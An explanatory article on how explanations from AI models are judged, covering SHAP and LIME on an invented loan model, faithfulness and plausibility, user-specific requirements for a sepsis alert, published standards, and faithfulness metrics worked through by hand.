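# Common standards for judging AI explanations across professions and users

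## Explanations, the people who use them and what quality means

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into ways of showing people why an AI model gave the output it did. These models learn from data, and many of the most accurate ones combine so many small calculations that even their makers cannot work out the reasons for an output by inspecting them. An explanation is what a person sees about the reasons for one output, such as a list of numbers, a coloured patch on a scan or a sentence. The method that produces it is called an explainer.

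In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that some systems, such as postal code sorting, need no explanation, either because errors have minor consequences or because people trust the system after long use. They argue that explanations are needed when designers cannot fully specify what they want. For example, a lender may want a fair model but have no complete definition of fairness to program into it. An explanation at least gives someone the chance to notice unfairness.

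The people who use AI explanations vary a great deal. A doctor has training but very little time, while a scientist studying a large data set may have days. *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) describes a university whose staff must know why an algorithm flagged a student as at risk, because the reason determines which support programme the student should get. A rejected loan applicant usually has no technical training and no access to the model, and wants to know what went wrong and what to change. These people have no common standard for judging an explanation. Predictive accuracy has well-defined measures, but according to Sokol and Vogt (2024) in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, the field lacks agreed criteria, protocols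 and frameworks for evaluating explanations.

### One loan and four forms of explanation

A small invented loan model makes the main forms of explanation easy to compare. The model checks whether an applicant has each of three adverse features: a high debt-to-income ratio (D), missed payments (M) and a short account history (A). It then computes a denial score from these features, and the lender denies any application that scores above 0.50.

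| Adverse features | Denial score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | approve |
| D | 0.60 | deny |
| M | 0.30 | approve |
| A | 0.10 | approve |
| D and M | 0.75 | deny |
| D and A | 0.60 | deny |
| M and A | 0.70 | deny |
| D, M and A | 0.80 | deny |

The applicant has all three features, scores 0.80 and is denied. The features interact. A short account history alone doesn't change the score, but added to missed payments it raises the score from 0.30 to 0.70.

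A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for its influence on the output. For this applicant, the numbers might be 0.36 for debt ratio, 0.26 for missed payments and 0.08 for short history. For an image, the numbers usually appear as a heatmap, with the influential regions in bright colours.

A *rationale* gives a set of features or words as the reasons, without numbers. Here it could be "debt ratio and missed payments". For text, it is a set of highlighted words, which can explain little. In a fact-checking case from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), the important words could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". These three separate words cannot show that the match between "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence supports the verdict.

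A *counterfactual explanation* describes changes to the input that would have changed the output. No single change would get this applicant approved, since clearing any one feature leaves a score of at least 0.60. Clearing both debt and missed payments would lead to approval, as would clearing debt and lengthening the account history. Both explanations are true and equally short, and one of them includes the feature that the attribution weighted least.

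A *natural-language explanation* gives the reasons in ordinary sentences, such as "We declined your application because your debts are high for your income and you have missed payments." A language model now usually writes this kind of explanation. It is the easiest of the four to read, but it has the loosest connection to the table above, because a language model could produce the same sentence without using the scores.

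### What SHAP and LIME compute

SHAP and LIME are two widely used explainers that produce feature attributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. SHAP starts from a base value, normally the model's average prediction, then adds the case's features one at a time and records how far each one moves the score. Because the order affects these amounts, SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

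For the loan, the base is a reference profile, the input we compare the case with, and here it is an applicant with nothing adverse and a score of 0.10. If debt is added first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.60, a contribution of 0.50. If it is added last, it contributes only 0.10, because missed payments and short history have already raised the score to 0.70. Over the six possible orders, debt adds 0.50 three times, 0.45 once and 0.10 twice, an average of 0.358. The same calculation gives 0.258 for missed payments and 0.083 for short history. Apart from rounding, the three averages add up to 0.70, the difference between the reference score of 0.10 and the applicant's score of 0.80.

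In symbols, write f(S) for the score when only the features in the set S are adverse, and n for the number of features. Feature i then receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. The fraction looks forbidding but is only the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among attributions that add up in this way, this is the only one that meets three conditions together. The numbers must sum to the model's output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature must not lose credit when the model changes so that the feature contributes as much as before or more. Exact calculation gets expensive quickly as features multiply, so in practice SHAP values are approximations.

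LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a model's prediction for a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most, and presents the weights in that sum as the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

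Suppose we fit such a sum to all eight rows of the loan table, counting every row equally to keep the arithmetic simple. The weights are 0.39 for debt, 0.29 for missed payments and 0.11 for short history. Added to a starting value of 0.10, they give 0.89, but the model's score is 0.80. A plain sum cannot represent the fact that account history matters only when there are also missed payments. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where a model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this simple kind. Lundberg and Lee make the related objection that LIME's choice of weights is a rule of thumb and does not guarantee numbers that add up to the model's output.

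### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

The two sets of numbers for the same loan differ, but a borrower would probably find either acceptable. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from *plausibility*, how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have one without the other. "We declined you because your account history is too short" would strike many borrowers as reasonable, but a longer history would have moved the score only from 0.80 to 0.75.

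Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation describes how the model reached that prediction. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

Asking people whether an explanation is faithful only measures how plausible they find it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to answer would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with reasons that human experts marked in advance also measures plausibility, since a model can reach its answer by a route no expert would take. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a lay reader may find a diagnosis full of technical terms persuasive where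 a doctor spots the flaw. Their paper is about the explanations that language models give of their own answers, which they describe as highly plausible and questionably faithful.

Another quality is *usefulness*, which is whether the explanation helps a person do a stated task better. A useful explanation can still be unfaithful, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In it, an explainer highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their performance improves, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

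Sokol and Vogt note that an explanation can also be correct but unhelpful for the task at hand. Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations that people can act on, and they treat faithfulness as necessary but not sufficient for that. The random-words explainer seems to contradict this because it is useful and entirely unfaithful, but specifying the task mostly resolves the conflict. Random highlights can help a reader decide whether to believe an answer, but they would badly mislead a borrower who tried to change what they highlighted. A claim that an explanation is useful therefore means little unless it specifies the user and the task.

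How, then, can anyone test faithfulness without relying on human opinion? Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the existing tests:

- two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, and models that reason in the same way make the same predictions;
- a model that gives similar answers to similar inputs has reasoned similarly about them;
- some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

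Jacovi and Goldberg report these assumptions without endorsing them, and the loan model already breaks the last one, because short history contributes nothing alone but 0.40 when combined with missed payments. Since every explanation simplifies, a determined critic can nearly always find a case where it departs from the model, so they think a verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" is unproductive. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is, and ask for which models, tasks and kinds of input it is faithful enough to use. A shared standard more or less has to do the same, because almost every explanation would fail a strict test.

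### Why a viewer cannot tell a bad explanation from a bad model

Medical imaging shows the problem in practice. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the approach of several recent publications. The COVID-negative images came from one American hospital, and the COVID-positive ones came from scientific figures and various websites. Heatmaps for these models sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the edges of the image or the small letters that radiographers place on a film to mark left and right.

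A radiologist who sees a heatmap highlight a letter on an X-ray knows that something is wrong, but can't tell from the picture alone whether the fault lies in the model or the explainer. The model may really use the letter, in which case the heatmap is accurate and the model is bad. Or the model may read the lungs properly while the explainer puts the colour in the wrong place. A sensible-looking heatmap is just as ambiguous, because it can come from a good model and a good explainer, or from a bad model whose fault a bad explainer happens to hide. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a large review of evaluation methods, sets out these combinations and finds only one in which a viewer who judges by appearance reaches the right conclusion.

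DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the heatmaps or the model was at fault by swapping the letter markers between COVID-positive and COVID-negative images. The predicted odds of COVID rose when an image received a marker typical of the positive set and fell in the opposite case, and the effect was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This showed that the heatmaps were right about the markers and the model was at fault. The models also lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, but that loss alone would not have shown whether the heatmaps were right.

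Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether a model is more likely to be right when its heatmap looks sensible. They used two models, each making 303,768 decisions about X-rays from three places, the hospital that supplied the training data, Stanford and Hanoi. They scored each map by how strongly the colour concentrated on the chest, then checked whether correct findings had better-scoring maps than wrong ones. At the training hospital, the map scores separated right from wrong about as well as a coin toss (0.484 and 0.524, where 0.5 is chance), while the models' own confidence did better (0.646 and 0.660). In Hanoi, one model's maps were somewhat informative (0.618), but still less so than its confidence (0.685).

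Colour on the chest is a crude measure of what looks right to a radiologist, since a map can cover the chest and still miss the disease. The maps also did poorly in a finer comparison. With Grad-CAM, a common way of making heatmaps, the brightest point fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined in at most 57.5% of cases, compared with 88.8% when radiologists chose the point. The maps did depend on what the models had learned, because they changed completely when the researchers scrambled parts of the trained models, but they gave readers almost no help in catching mistakes.

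### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted ways of testing explanations into three levels, and most later work uses their names.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks. For a diagnostic model, doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanation. For a system that gives homework hints, evaluators measure how well students do on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim also propose comparing the results with how much an explanation from another human would have helped. This level measures what evaluators actually care about, but it is expensive and takes a lot of experts' time.

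*Human-grounded* evaluation uses lay people and simpler tasks that keep the essential features of the real one. Participants may choose the better of two explanations. In a harder version, they see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output or say which change to the input would produce a different output. A lay participant could do either of these harder tasks with the loan model in a minute or two, and researchers can check the answer against the model.

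*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. A computer calculates a stand-in for quality, such as the length of the explanation or how much the score changes when the features it names are removed. These metrics are easy to run and repeat, and they suit early versions of a method or cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate after studies with people have shown that the kind of explanation works, but researchers can easily skip those studies.

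*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects serious arguments for evaluating explanations without human participants. The arguments are that participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which penalises methods that accurately report a model's odd behaviour, and that results from user studies are hard to replicate or compare. Sokol and Vogt, however, cite evidence that realistic tests with domain experts can give very different results from simplified ones. Both points hold, and they concern different qualities. Faithfulness depends only on how an explanation relates to the model, so human opinion just makes it harder to measure. Usefulness depends on whether the explanation helps a person with a job to do, and no automatic metric can establish that without the person.

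### How fragmented measurement is

Nauta and colleagues also tried to organize the qualities of an explanation. They drew twelve properties from the literature and called them the Co-12.

| Property | What it concerns | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | faithfulness to the model | content |
| Completeness | how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers | content |
| Consistency | identical inputs get identical explanations | content |
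| Continuity | similar inputs get similar explanations | content |
| Contrastivity | answers to "why not?" and "what if?" | content |
| Covariate complexity | whether people can understand the features it uses | content |
| Compactness | size | presentation |
| Composition | format and organisation | presentation |
| Confidence | whether it includes a measure of certainty, and how accurate that is | presentation |
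| Context | relevance to the user's needs | user |
| Coherence | agreement with prior knowledge, in other words plausibility | user |
| Controllability | whether the user can influence it | user |

They then examined 312 papers from major AI conferences between 2014 and 2020 that introduced a new explanation method. Of these, 33% offered only a few examples that looked good as evidence. 22% reported a user study, and 23% of those studies involved domain experts, or about one paper in twenty overall. Of the papers that measured something, 73 measured only one of the twelve properties, often coherence, so much of the field's numerical evidence concerns whether explanations look right.

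Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reached a bleaker result in a later and much broader count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of the 18,254 papers they found by keyword, they could identify only 128, or 0.7%, that tested explanations on people. This figure is probably too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" but not for "user study", the most common term. They reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. The weaknesses they describe in the 128 papers are in some ways more worrying than the percentage. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts, and many asked little more than whether participants thought the explanation was explainable.

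Automatic metrics have multiplied. Dembinsky and colleagues gathered 362 publications that each proposed a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the results into 41 groups under seven desirable qualities: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity (their word for faithfulness), continuity, consistency and efficiency. Eighteen groups directly target fidelity, and the review found no accepted way to choose among them. Twenty-five groups apply to feature attributions, but the literature directly supports only two for natural-language explanations, the form that people now meet most often in chatbots.

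The catalogues also disagree with each other. Nauta and colleagues treat contrastivity as a separate property, while Dembinsky and colleagues file most of its metrics under plausibility. Velmurugan and colleagues, who list twenty criteria for tabular data alone, found that earlier schemes use three names, stability, continuity and robustness, for the requirement that similar cases get similar explanations. One scheme defines completeness as the number of cases covered, and another as the amount of model behaviour covered. One survey defines both "faithfulness" and "coherence" as agreement with what people already believe, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep separate from faithfulness. Two teams can therefore both report high faithfulness after measuring different things.

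Even if people agreed on terms, the scores would still be hard to interpret. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics come with a threshold for what counts as good, and the best they can recommend for now is comparing an explanation with a naive or random one. A hospital can use this comparison to check that its heatmaps beat chance, but not to decide whether they are good enough to show to doctors.

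## Writing down what each user needs from an explanation

A hospital cannot decide whether its AI explanations are good enough until it has written down what they are for. Before running a metric or recruiting participants, it should record who receives the explanation, which decision it supports, what is being claimed about the model, and what would count as failure. People often leave out the claim about the model. For example, "raised lactate" beside a sepsis warning could mean that lactate moved the model's score, or only that doctors regard it as a sign of sepsis. A test of faithfulness applies only to the first meaning.

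Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) similarly start by asking, in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, who needs the explanation, what it should explain and how to deliver it. For a model that detects early disease, the explanation might cover the features behind one prediction or the overall rate of false alarms. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) recommends collecting the questions users ask. These include why the model made a prediction, how to get a different one, how accurate the model is, what data it learned from and what users can do with its output. A feature attribution answers only the first of these questions.

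*Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) followed the development of a system for classifying COVID-19 patients for intensive care and found that the developers, subject experts, decision makers and wider audience needed different explanations of the same system.

### One hospital alert and four requirements

Suppose a hospital model estimates each patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within twelve hours, and sends an alert when the estimate exceeds 20%. At two in the morning, it estimates a 32% chance for a woman recovering from bowel surgery. The explanation starts from the average patient's 6% and adds 12 percentage points for raised lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen), 9 for a fast heart rate and 7 for recent surgery, then subtracts 2 for a normal temperature. This case and the pass marks below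 are invented, and a real hospital would have to set its own pass marks.

*The clinician.* The doctor on call has about a minute to decide whether to examine the patient and order tests. She wants to know why the alert fired, mostly so that she can spot a false alarm. For instance, the lactate reading may be too high because the sample sat too long before the laboratory tested it. The explanation fails if it leads her to trust a bad reading or dismiss a real case. To test it, researchers could show doctors past alerts, some with faulty readings planted in them. The explanation passes if, with a minute per alert, doctors who see it catch more of the faulty readings than doctors who see only the score, without dismissing more real cases.

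In the morning a nurse gives the patient a written summary. She has to decide whether to accept more tests, and she may be the only person who can spot an error in her record. The summary fails if she concludes that she has sepsis, or that the software has shown her surgery to be the cause. The hospital could require that nine out of ten patients, after reading the summary, can say that the alert was an estimate and name what raised it. When researchers plant a false item, such as an operation the patient never had, most patients should point it out.

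Some of this checking can happen before any patient reads the text. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built a system that explains one stroke or diabetes prediction separately to a clinician, a patient and a data scientist. All three texts draw on the same fixed record of the prediction and its SHAP values. A language model then checks that each text

- contains nothing that is missing from the record;
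- keeps the direction and relative size of each SHAP value;
- describes the model's behaviour and makes no claim about causes or diagnosis;
- gives no treatment advice;
- suits its reader.

In one stroke case, the checker rejected a text for a patient that gave hypertension and gender as reasons for a positive prediction, although both had lowered the score. The system's texts for clinicians and patients beat all eleven alternatives in preference tests, but preference doesn't show that a patient understood the text. The checks also compare the text with the SHAP values rather than with the model, so if those values are wrong, all three readers get the same error.

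The hospital's *auditor* decides whether the alert stays in use, and on which wards. He looks for patterns across thousands of patients, so one patient's explanation matters little to him. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are already worried, so a model could learn to respond to whether the test was ordered and ignore its result. The explanation "Lactate, 12 points" would look the same either way. The hospital could train several versions of the model, some with exactly that flaw, and ask auditors to pick out the flawed ones. The explanations pass only if auditors do better with them than with accuracy figures alone.

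*The lawyer.* Three years later the woman sues over late treatment, and her lawyer must decide whether to argue that the doctor ignored a warning. The lawyer needs to know what the model computed that night and what the doctor saw. By then the vendor has probably updated the model, and an explainer that relies on random samples, as LIME does, may give different numbers each time it runs. An independent expert must therefore be able to reproduce the score, the explanation and the screen from stored records alone, but the explanation doesn't have to be quick to read.

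An explanation can easily meet one of these requirements and fail the others. A line reading "lactate, heart rate, surgery" might be ideal at two in the morning, but it leaves out the temperature, which the lawyer's expert would need to make the numbers add up.

### What published standards fix and leave open

None of the main published documents would settle whether the alert meets these four requirements, though each of them helps with part of the job. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) wrote *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* for NIST, the US government's measurement institute. They propose that an explainable system should:

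- give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes;
- make them understandable to the people who receive them;
- describe correctly how it produced the output;
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

Under the last principle, a sepsis model designed for adults should decline to score a child.

Phillips and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of metric open. Their example, the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", does not explain why forecasters issued it and might score badly for accuracy, but people can understand it and act on it at once. They survey many ways of testing understanding and accuracy but select none, and they found little work on testing whether a system recognises its own limits. The report therefore gives a hospital four good headings but no test procedure or pass mark for any of them.

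IEEE (2022), an international association of engineers, went further with its standard 7001 on the transparency of autonomous systems, which include medical software as well as robots. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who helped to draft the standard, describe the draft in *IEEE P7001*. It has separate scales for five groups: users; the general public and bystanders; safety certifiers; accident investigators; and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 to 5, and an assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has the property that a level requires. The published version keeps five levels for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

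In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) summarise the scale for users:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | no transparency |
| 1 | general information on how the system works |
| 2 | the same information in interactive form |
| 3 | answers to "why?" about specific cases |
| 4 | answers to "what if?" |
| 5 | continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

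A hospital could use this as a rough pass mark by requiring level 3 in a contract and checking for it on delivery. But the check would show only that the system answers "why?", and the doctor could still miss every faulty lactate reading. The draft defines transparency as honest information, which rules out false answers in principle, but a yes-or-no check can't measure how closely an answer matches what the model did.

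The patient also has no obvious place among the five groups. Winikoff and colleagues report that in the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system, the users are clinicians. The scale for bystanders starts with the system identifying itself as a machine and then adds warnings about data collection, which are little help to someone deciding whether to accept more tests. The lawyer is better served, since Winfield and colleagues expect lawyers to draw on the findings of accident investigators and consider a recorder like an aircraft's black box essential for autonomous systems.

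The patient does appear, as the "AI subject", in *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (TS 6254). ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, published this technical specification in September 2025. It covers the objectives of users, developers, auditors, regulators and several other groups, and describes methods that could serve them. Its stated scope is guidance on which methods apply where, and about two of its sixty-odd pages cover how to evaluate the part of a system that produces explanations.

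The March 2025 ISO/IEC draft defines an explanation as the expression of either a "rationale" or a "justification" in a form people can understand. A rationale here means the information the system actually based its decision on, not just a set of highlighted words or features. A justification only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not the system used it. Even if the sepsis model had responded only to the surgery, "raised lactate and a fast heart rate" could still count as a justification, and so as an explanation. A hospital that wants faithfulness would therefore have to ask specifically for a rationale.

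The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how closely the outcomes that an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. Phillips and colleagues note that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still mislead people about how it works, so even a perfect match would not be enough.

### The scoresheet, item by item

Winikoff and colleagues thought that the existing standards were too general to specify or assess explanations, so they wrote a one-page scoresheet with a supporting checklist. An assessor first identifies the users, their goals and the risks, then fills in the boxes. Suppose the hospital bought its sepsis alert from a vendor that keeps its code and data private and has never tested its SHAP values against the model. The sheet might look like this:

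| Item | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source code available | no | the vendor keeps it private |
| Training data available | no | the vendor keeps it private |
| Access to developers | yes | the support contract includes it |
| Access to trusted domain experts | yes | the hospital has a sepsis team |
| Reliability of explanations | low | the SHAP values are approximate and untested |
| Steps taken to ensure reliability | none | the vendor ran no checks |
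| *How* the system works | yes | the manual covers its structure and process |
| *How well* it works | no | the manual gives accuracy but no risks or limitations |
| Information about training data | partial | the manual names the source hospitals but not how the vendor selected patients |
| Individually customised | yes | doctors and patients get different texts |
| Interactive | no | users cannot ask for more |
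| Indication of confidence | no | 32% is the risk, with no sign of how sure the model is |
| Scope of generalisation | no | nothing shows how far lactate could change before the reasons did |
| Concepts used | features | the explanation uses no examples, goals, beliefs or other listed concepts |
| Questions about the past | "did?", "why?" | it cannot answer "why not?" or "why this rather than that?" |
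| Questions about the future | "will?" | the alert is a forecast |
| Hypothetical questions | none | users cannot try other values |
| Generation of explanations | fully automated | the text appears with the alert |

The item on reliability, which Winikoff and colleagues call veracity, matters most for the doctor. They suggest testing it by having the assessor look for two cases that the model treats differently even though everything named in the explanation is the same in both. Suppose two patients have identical lactate, heart rate and surgical history, but only one sets off the alert. An explanation that names only those three features must have left out whatever made the difference. A hospital could run this test without seeing the vendor's code, but the sheet records the result only as "low" or "high" and doesn't define the boundary between them.

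The entries also depend on who will use the explanation. A manual that tells a nurse enough about how the system works may give the auditor far too little detail, so the hospital would need to fill in the sheet once for each use or annotate it heavily. The sheet has no box for the lawyer. Winikoff and colleagues chose not to require a recorder like the one in IEEE's draft because a system can produce explanations without one. That is true on the night of the alert, but the recorder may be the lawyer's only source three years later.

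Counting ticks would be a mistake, as one of the authors' trials shows. They filled in the sheet for six systems, including ChatGPT as a source of travel recommendations. ChatGPT handled a range of questions about its suggestions quite well, though they had expected it to do poorly. But they found no information on any steps taken to make its explanations reflect its actual reasons. A chatbot can therefore get many ticks for the kinds of question it answers even if its answers are unreliable. So far only the authors have used the sheet, and nobody knows whether two independent assessors would fill it in the same way.

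### Why requirements should name a task

Labels such as "clinician", "patient", "auditor" and "lawyer" hide large differences between people. For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals with experience of AI or autonomous systems, and all but two had worked in more than one role. Developers spoke as former users, and many interviewees talked about what other people needed to understand. People with different job titles also shared some needs. Legal and contracting professionals wanted similar things, for example, and both end users and policy analysts needed to know about unusual cases where a system might fail.

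Only about half of the interviewees said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Some had no interest in how a system worked, while others wanted deep technical detail. Several preferred to change the inputs and watch what happened, and many cared more about the data than about the model's inner workings. One described having to give a commander an answer without knowing how the software had reached it. *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems* (Hoffman, Klein and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, called the concept of a "stakeholder" misleading.

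The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through their own professional contacts. Everyone in it had a postgraduate degree, so it provides little evidence about how patients differ. But the sample is good evidence against writing one requirement for each profession. If 18 fairly similar professionals disagree about whether they want an explanation at all, a requirement such as "clinicians need feature attributions" is unlikely to hold for a whole hospital.

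Even a careful list of needs by role can be wrong for some people in that role. In *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, Krutský, Němeček and colleagues (2025) link six qualities to the roles and high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act, which includes a right to explanation. They say every explanation should be faithful, and that one given to a person affected by a decision should also be easy to understand and suggest how to change the outcome. That suits a rejected loan applicant. The woman with raised lactate is also affected by a decision, but she can't choose a lower reading, and lowering the score wouldn't help her unless it also made her safer.

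A requirement tied to a task avoids much of this trouble. "Decide within a minute whether this alert rests on a faulty reading" applies equally to a doctor and to a nurse covering the ward. When the same doctor sits on the audit committee the following week, the auditor's requirement applies to her instead. Whether she likes explanations doesn't matter, because the test measures how many faulty readings people catch. If doctors catch just as many without an explanation, this task doesn't need one. People who prefer to experiment can use a tool that lets them change the lactate value instead of reading an explanation. If a nurse has to pass the reasons for an alert on to a doctor, that is a separate task, which the hospital can test by asking the doctor what she understood.

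People doing the same task bring different knowledge to it. *Beyond expertise and roles* (2021) proposes describing what people know separately from what they need. A hospital can apply this by testing explanations with the full range of staff who answer alerts and reporting each group's results. If it reported only the average, an explanation that helps senior doctors but misleads new nurses could pass.

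## Measuring faithfulness

The words "raised lactate" beside a sepsis alert may be a claim about the model. Checking that claim requires access to the model, but no doctors or patients. Most faithfulness metrics work by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the new score with the old one. They differ in which features they change and what counts as a good result, so two metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

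### Six metrics on one loan

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) restates the best-known metrics in a common notation, which the table below simplifies. Here s is the model's score for the output it gave (for the loan, the denial score), x is the case, R is the set of features a rationale names, φ is the list of numbers in a feature attribution, and S is a set of features the evaluator picks at random.

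| Metric | Calculation | Good result | What it takes the explanation to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(x without R) | high | the score depends on the named features |
| Sufficiency | s(x) − s(R alone) | low | the named features are enough to support the score |
| Infidelity | average of (sum of φ over S − [s(x) − s(x without S)])² | low | the numbers predict how far the score falls |
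| Faithfulness correlation | correlation between the sum of φ over S and s(x) − s(x without S), for sets S of one size | high | larger numbers go with larger falls |
| Deletion curve | area under s(x without the top k features) as k grows | low | the score collapses when the top-ranked features go first |
| Insertion curve | area under s(top k features alone) as k grows | high | the score recovers when the top-ranked features return first |

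In its general form, infidelity covers any change to the input, including a small change to a number. Infidelity is E[(φᵀI − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²], where I is the change and E is the average over the changes the evaluator tries.

For the loan, removing a feature means setting it to its value in the reference profile, an applicant with nothing adverse. Our applicant scores 0.80. Without the high debt ratio (D), the score is 0.70, so an explanation that names D gets 0.10 on comprehensiveness. With D alone, the score is 0.60, so the same explanation gets 0.20 on sufficiency. The score is 0.60 without missed payments (M) and 0.30 with M alone, so an explanation that names M gets 0.20 on comprehensiveness and 0.50 on sufficiency.

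Plotting the two curves requires ranking all three features. If D is ranked first, M second and short account history (A) last, deleting them in that order lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.70 and then to 0.10, where it stays after the third deletion. Swapping D and M changes only the score after the first deletion, from 0.70 to 0.60.

| Metric | D named or ranked first | M named or ranked first | Better explanation |
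|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.10 | 0.20 | M |
| Sufficiency | 0.20 | 0.50 | D |
| Deletion area | 0.42 | 0.38 | M |
| Insertion area | 0.60 | 0.50 | D |

All of these results are correct. D is the only feature that would by itself get an application denied, so it does well when the test keeps the named feature and drops the rest. Removing D from this application makes little difference, because M and A together score 0.70 without it.

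The two metrics can give different rankings even when explanations name two features. "D and A" scores better than "M and A" on comprehensiveness (0.50 against 0.20) but worse on sufficiency (0.20 against 0.10, where lower is better). "D and M" scores best on both metrics, with 0.70 for comprehensiveness and 0.05 for sufficiency.

Many other metrics are variations on these six. One averages the fall in the score over the first steps of the deletion curve. Another, the prediction gap, adds random noise to the top-ranked features and counts a rise in the score as much as a fall. In the sepsis alert, for example, the patient's normal temperature lowered the score, so the score rises when temperature is removed. An explanation that named temperature as a reason for the alert would get a negative comprehensiveness but could still do well on the prediction gap.

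### The Shapley values and what they predict

SHAP's numbers for the loan are averages over the six orders in which the features can be included, shown in the table below. Each row shows how much each feature adds to the score when it is included in that order.

| Order | D | M | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, M, A | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| D, A, M | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| M, D, A | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
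| M, A, D | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A, D, M | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| A, M, D | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.258 | 0.083 |

All of these amounts depend on the reference profile, and any attribution whose numbers add up needs one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a short proof, illustrated here with a lender whose model scores everyone 0.30. No feature affects the score, so every feature should get zero. But zeros can't add up to 0.30, so the numbers can only add up to the difference from another case's score.

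Choosing a different reference case can change which reason ranks first. Suppose the lender's typical approved applicant also has a short account history, and the reference score is still 0.10. A now gets zero because both applicants share it. D adds 0.50 if it comes before M and 0.10 if it comes after, an average of 0.30. M adds 0.60 if it comes before D and 0.20 if it comes after, an average of 0.40. Missed payments are now the main reason, even though the model, the applicant and the reference score are the same.

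An evaluator can test whether the original Shapley values predict the model's behavior by resetting one feature at a time. The score falls by 0.10 for D, 0.20 for M and 0.05 for A, but the Shapley values predict falls of 0.36, 0.26 and 0.08, which gives an infidelity of 0.024. An attribution that lists the three observed falls has an infidelity of zero, the best possible value.

But if the evaluator also resets every pair of features and all three together, the Shapley values do better, with an infidelity of 0.015 against 0.058 for the list of single falls. That list predicts that resetting all three features would lower the score by 0.35, but the score would fall by 0.70. Faithfulness correlation is just as sensitive to which combinations of features the evaluator resets. For the Shapley values, it is 0.47 with single features and 0.96 with pairs.

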